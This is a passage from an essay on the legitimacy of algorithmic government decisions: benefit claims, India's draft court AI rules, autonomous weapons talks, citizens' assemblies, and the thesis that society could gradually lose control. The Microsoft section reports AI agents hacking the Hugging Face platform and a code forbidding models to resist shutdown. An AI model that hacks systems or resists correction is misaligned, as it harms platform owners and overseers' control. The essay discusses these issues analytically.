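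He thinks citizens need to know more than a system's general purpose, though he wouldn't require them to read code. Our claimant with multiple sclerosis would need to know which facts lowered her award, so that she could dispute whether they should count. This is hard because companies and governments keep their methods secret, machine learning produces rules that nobody wrote, and each program works together with many others. A legislature could reduce the secrecy by extending open-records laws to the private vendors that supply the government's software. American open-records laws don't directly reach those vendors now, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*.

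Danaher doubts that it would be practical to stop using such systems, because the devices that collect the data are everywhere and people hardly notice them. He also doubts that it would be right. Tax agencies are short of staff, and software can spot evasion that inspectors miss, which helps to pay for public services. Some software may also be fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has suggested that a privileged majority may dislike automated profiling because its members expect human officers to be biased in their favour. Danaher is more cautious, since designers can build the same bias into software, but he thinks careful designers could reduce it.

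The alternative is to keep the systems and find some way for people to take part. He considers four:

1. People could review the machine's decisions. But no reviewer can assess a system that nobody can interpret, and if only experts can interpret it, the public ends up under the rule of experts.
2. People could improve their own minds with drugs or implants. Even the cleverest human couldn't follow a system that sorts billions of pieces of data.
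3. Citizens could record the authorities as closely as the authorities record them. They would then have more data but no better idea of how the software uses it.
4. Everyone could have a personal AI to interpret the government's. Most people would depend on a company to build it, and they might simply accept its conclusions. When chess players teamed up with computers, top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the machine too often.

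Danaher thinks a combination might work, such as a law that allows only systems the best human minds can understand, plus technology that brings more people up to that level. He is pessimistic about getting the technology in time.

The personal AI has arrived before the implants. Our claimant could already ask a chatbot what her decision letter means, but the chatbot can explain only what the agency has disclosed. If the letter awards 12 hours without giving reasons, the chatbot can only guess at them.

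### Replies to Danaher

Chomanski (2022) argues in *Legitimacy and automated decisions* that publishing an algorithm lets everyone examine it, but hardly anyone can understand it without time and training. Similarly, a town that must consult its residents before it changes a law could hold the meeting somewhere they can reach only by helicopter, so that everyone may attend but hardly anyone can. Most voters also have little reason to learn how the algorithm works, since one vote almost never changes a result and few of them expect to deal with the child protection service or a bail judge. Researchers call this *rational ignorance*. People who do face these systems have a reason to learn about them, but they are often poor and so least able to.

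Chomanski then asks what we are comparing algorithms with. In his example, Queen Oona judges criminal cases. She is harsher when she is hungry, and she likes to please the nobles. A sage who never explains herself begins to advise the queen, and independent auditors find that the verdicts become more accurate. In one version of the story, Oona then develops a knack for judging that she can't put into words, and her accuracy rises further. In another, she reaches the same accuracy by deferring to the sage whenever they disagree. She can't explain some of her verdicts in either version, so Chomanski argues that anyone who would welcome the knack should also accept the deference.

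Human judges aren't very transparent either. In one study that Chomanski cites, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but their decisions mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Chomanski concludes that voters may have little to lose from algocracy, or rule by algorithm, because they never understood how officials decided. He would look at whether algocracy improves results.

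This account depends heavily on auditors, and somebody has to appoint them and tell them what a correct verdict is. That is manageable for guilt, since the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, but no auditor can discover how many hours of help our claimant ought to get. Public scrutiny also doesn't require every voter to understand the system. Few Australians could have explained what was wrong with Robodebt's income averaging, but a tribunal member could, and so eventually could the courts and the press. If nobody can interpret a system, these few people have no basis for scrutinizing it. Chomanski gives good reasons not to expect ordinary voters to audit systems themselves, but voters still lose something when the professionals can't understand the system either.

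In a different reply, Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to a breach of the government's obligations or the public's rights. This seems right. An agency wrongs nobody by using software that no one can follow to sort its post, but a refusal that no one can explain may deprive a claimant of her appeal.

Volkov adds that algorithms don't seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant way, so critics need a different reason to call rule by algorithm illegitimate. This is a problem for critics of an imagined state in which software governs by itself, but it matters less for the systems governments use today, because the agency that buys the software still has obligations. If the agency can't give our claimant the reasons it owes her, it is at fault even if a program can't be.

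The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks the powerful should explain themselves to everyone on whose behalf they act, which for a benefits agency includes the public. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, asks what kind of explanation would help. One popular kind tells people what would have to change for them to get a different result. Suppose a child protection tool tells a mother that she could keep her child if she moved house and entered treatment. She can't check whether the advice makes sense, and she can hardly refuse it. Pamuk argues that the explanation gives her more power to reach her goal but also gives the state more power over her life. Full technical disclosure, by contrast, mostly empowers the private experts who can read it.

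Pamuk proposes a *system-level justification*, in which the government defends the whole system to the public using standards set through politics. Our claimant's agency would have to explain why its tool scores washing but not loneliness, who benefits and who loses, and who is responsible for those choices. This would help voters and campaigners more than it would help her with her own claim, because she would still need to know why she got 12 hours.

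### What each candidate knows and gains

If legitimacy depends on both results and procedure, whoever draws the line should know enough to draw it well and should be accountable to someone else. The candidates differ a good deal in knowledge and accountability.

| Who might decide | What it knows | What it gains from automation | Who can overrule it | What remedy it can offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
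| Legislature | Competing public priorities, but little about individual tools | Lower spending and more uniform decisions | Voters, and courts where a constitution allows | A new law, or compensation for everyone affected |
| Courts | The cases that people bring | Shorter queues in their own work | Higher courts, and often the legislature | Cancelling a decision |
| Regulators | Complaints and records from many organisations | Little directly | Courts and the legislature | Fines and orders to stop |
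| Professions | The work, and what a tool leaves out | Less routine work, but perhaps less status and pay | Employers and the legislature | Discipline for members |
| Organisations that use the tool | Their own cases, costs and overrides | Savings and speed | Regulators and courts | Reconsidering a case, or dropping the tool |
| AI developers | How they built and tested the model | Sales | Legislatures, regulators and, to some extent, customers | A corrected model |
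| People the decisions affect | Their own circumstances | Faster and perhaps fairer decisions | Nearly everyone else | Refusing consent, where the law lets them |
| Citizens' deliberation | What people think after hearing the evidence | Mixed, since members include taxpayers and claimants | Usually the legislature | Usually only a recommendation |

Organisations that use a tool often know most about its performance and also gain most from using it. UnitedHealth had records of how it rewarded the staff who worked with nH Predict, but a court had to order it to release them. Regulators have less to gain, but they are slow. French drivers complained about Uber in 2020, and the Dutch regulator fined the company in 2026, about four years after Uber says it ended the last of the practices at issue.

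Professionals know things that no vendor does, such as which symptoms patients tend to hide, but they also have an interest in keeping their authority. Two-thirds of the Chinese doctors put their own autonomy ahead of an AI's effectiveness, and they may have been protecting their patients or themselves. A medical association that drew the line alone would have trouble telling which motive was at work.

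### Courts that write their own rules

India offers the clearest example of a court drawing the line for itself. On 3 June 2026, the Supreme Court of India published a draft of its *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), which would cover tribunals and every court in the country. The regulations weren't in force on 1 October, when the Chief Justice called them a draft in a speech covered by ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026).

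Under the draft, AI may only assist, and judges alone decide matters of law, fact and justice. It bans AI risk scores completely, including scores for bail, reoffending and witness credibility, and no authority could relax that ban. The officer who supervises a tool must be free to accept, change or reject its output, a power that Australia's NDIS officials are losing. But the draft also creates a presumption in favour of adopting AI responsibly, so a court that refuses a tool for a task such as translation or scheduling has to give written reasons.

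Judges would hold most of the power over these rules. A new national body would include six judges and at least six other members, nearly all of whom the Chief Justice of India would choose, with no seat reserved for litigants. Courts would audit their tools in-house at least once a year and could not share the code or data with outsiders for an audit elsewhere. Anyone harmed by a banned use would apply to the court that had used the system, though other legal remedies would remain open. The Chief Justice could, within limits, relax most other provisions by giving written reasons.

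A good argument for this arrangement is that ministers could influence cases in which the government is a party if they chose the software that judges rely on. But judges are poorly placed to decide whether machines do some of their work better. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, about 90% of judges predicted misconduct less accurately than a simple tool. A committee of judges might ban such a tool because it treats defendants as statistics, or because it makes judges look bad, and outsiders could not tell from an in-house audit which was the reason. The ban applies to AI systems, so it might not cover a points table that a clerk fills in by hand.

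The public originally had 17 days to comment. The Supreme Court of India gave people more time after requests (*Extension of time for submission of views/comments*, 2026). Individual courts have drawn their own lines. Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts* reports that the Kerala High Court prohibits generative AI in drafting judgments, while the Gujarat High Court uses predictive software to manage its caseload.

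Courts have a stronger claim to this authority when they review someone else's use of AI. On 2 September 2026 India's Supreme Court cancelled a customs penalty of 4.25 billion rupees against a diamond trader, because the official who imposed it had relied on precedents, apparently produced by AI, that were misdescribed or didn't exist. According to ETV Bharat's Hindi report on the ruling (2026), the Gujarat High Court had earlier dismissed the trader's appeal. The remedy worked, but it took nearly 11 months and required a litigant who could afford to reach the country's highest court.

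### A developer's promise of control

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models that puts human control ahead of finishing a task. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said the matter was urgent because about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. Microsoft invited public comments for six weeks. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027.

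Developers, unlike courts, can train a model to stop when someone tells it to. An override button is useless if the system works around it. Microsoft also has commercial reasons to want models that people can control. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, points out that unpredictable models have slowed adoption because businesses won't trust them with critical work. Suleyman told him that keeping control would mean giving up some capability, so the code may also have a drawback for Microsoft.

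But the humans in control would mainly be Microsoft and its customers. If a benefits agency told an obedient model to cut every award by a fifth, the model could comply without resisting anyone's control. The claimant would be no better off than with a disobedient model, and possibly worse off. The code protects the power of those who run the system, and someone else has to limit how they use it. Microsoft can also rewrite the code at any time, unless a law or contract prevents it.

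### Rules that one country can't make alone

Some limits on automated decision-making are hard for one government to maintain alone. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a human command. A country that requires a human decision before each strike may fear losing to an enemy whose weapons react faster, so even a legislature that wants human control has a reason not to require it.

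Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva since the mid-2010s. In November 2026 they decided to begin developing international rules, but left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The talks work by consensus, so a few reluctant states can hold up or weaken a text, and both the United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty.

An international agreement could remove each country's fear of being the only one to hold back. But the states with the most advanced weapons have the most to lose from strict rules, and they can stay outside any treaty they dislike. A nonbinding agreement might still influence what armies buy and how they train, but it would not give the family of someone killed by mistake a court to go to. People who might become targets have no separate voice in the talks and must rely on governments, some of which may use the weapons against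 them.

### Citizens' deliberation

Susienka thinks the public should discuss its values and work out which decisions to reserve for people. She knows the public might not share her own view. In a 2021 poll, more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI, and she takes this result as a reason to ask why people trust one another so little.

A vote or a poll would face the problem of rational ignorance that Chomanski describes, but a citizens' assembly might partly avoid it. A government could choose 100 people at random and pay them to spend several weekends questioning experts, officials and claimants. Each member would be one of 100 people deciding rather than one of millions, so they would have more reason to learn how the tool works. They could also hear how a wrong refusal affects a person before deciding how bad it is.

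Random selection works less well for decisions that affect few people. The NDIS supports about 750,000 Australians in a population of roughly 28 million, so an assembly of 100 would typically include three participants at most, and often fewer because many are children. The organisers could reserve more seats for them, but somebody would have to decide how many. Officials could also choose experts who share their views, or ignore the result. An assembly therefore seems better suited to telling a legislature what informed citizens think than to replacing it.

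Susienka also worries that automation may wear away the habits that deliberation needs. If people stop making hard judgements about one another, they may get worse at discussing who should make them.

### Could society lose the ability to redraw the line?

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a much larger claim of this kind. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever tried to take power. The mechanism runs roughly as follows:

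1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers.
2. This dependence gives people influence beyond their votes, because they can strike, resign or refuse an order.
3. As AI does more of the work well and cheaply, organisations that keep people in those roles lose out to competitors that don't. Each replacement may be sensible by itself.
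4. People keep their formal rights, but institutions have less need to respond to them.
5. The losses reinforce each other. Companies that need few workers can still lobby the government, so citizens who turn to politics to protect themselves find their influence weaker there too.

A society might then decide that it had automated too much and be unable to do anything about it.

The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that officials with different views and incentives contest decisions inside government institutions, and that a liberal state depends on this internal resistance. America's founders designed the separation of powers on the assumption that people would staff the institutions. A minister who wants to unlawfully cut off thousands of claimants needs many officials to cooperate, and some may object or talk to a journalist. If software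 does the officials' work, the minister may need the cooperation of only a few engineers.

One reply from critics is that people will have AI too. If assistants do what their users want, citizens could use them to follow legislation, contest decisions and organise, and would presumably tell them to resist any loss of power. This reply depends on who can afford the best systems and on whether assistants would help millions of people act together.

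Another reply is that people's rights don't depend on their usefulness. Most pensioners don't work, but they vote in large numbers and governments court them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. States that live on oil revenue might be a closer comparison, because they depend less on taxpayers. Many are undemocratic, but political scientists dispute whether oil is the cause, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil.

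Governments can also reverse course. Australia abandoned Robodebt, and the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. But both reversals came after years of harm and relied on judges, journalists and politicians who could still understand what had happened. And officials' resistance isn't always good for the people they serve, since the asylum judge who admitted 5% of applicants was also exercising independent judgement.

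Nobody has tested the whole chain, and there is little direct evidence for or against the forecast that humanity could permanently lose control. A smaller version of this claim needs far fewer assumptions. If an agency dismisses its assessors and stops training new ones, parliament can order a return to human decisions, but the agency will have nobody competent to make them for some years. As a precaution against this, India's draft rules would require every High Court to keep a manual or other alternative to its AI systems in case they fail, and to test it periodically.

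### Who should decide about the benefit claim?

Someone has to decide how much worse it is to wrongly refuse a claim than to wrongly grant one, because that ratio determines the outcome of doubtful claims and cannot be derived from data.

The agency is a bad choice to set the ratio of wrong refusals to wrong awards, because it pays for wrong awards from its own budget while claimants bear most of the harm of wrong refusals. Claimants have the opposite incentive. A developer that trained the tool on past awards would copy whatever ratio earlier officials had used, perhaps without anyone noticing. Courts mostly hear from people the agency refused, and judges don't have to find the money for awards. The legislature has the best claim to set the ratio because it answers to both claimants and taxpayers, though ideally an assembly with more than three seats for claimants would consider the question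 first. The legislature could still be too harsh on an unpopular minority, which is a reason to let courts enforce a minimum standard of care.

Approving full automation takes more technical knowledge. The agency could decide by itself to let software check ages against a register, as long as people can get mistakes corrected. But letting software set the hours of help takes over a judgement about what is reasonable. Parliament should probably have to approve that specifically, after an independent body has tested the tool on a random sample of claims and published the results. If a minister had a general power to add new kinds of automated decision, the government could skip this approval.

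Parliament could also make the approval expire after, say, three years. Defaults matter, as shown by the NDIS rule that a request is refused if it is still undecided after 90 days. An expiry date would make the agency show that the tool still works, rather than leaving critics to find the time and votes to stop a system that has become routine. Renewal might turn into a formality, and the agency would need a plan for paying people if renewal failed, but someone would at least have to review the tool.

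Both individual decisions and the use of the tool need to be reversible. Our claimant needs an official who can change the 12 hours, and then a tribunal that can set a new figure instead of sending her back to the same tool. To protect other claimants, a court or regulator needs the power to suspend the tool, and a ruling against its method has to apply to similar cases, unlike the early tribunal rulings against Robodebt. The agency also needs enough trained officials to take over the tool's work. Keeping them would cost money every year, even when the tool worked perfectly, and a finance ministry looking for savings would be tempted to cut them first.
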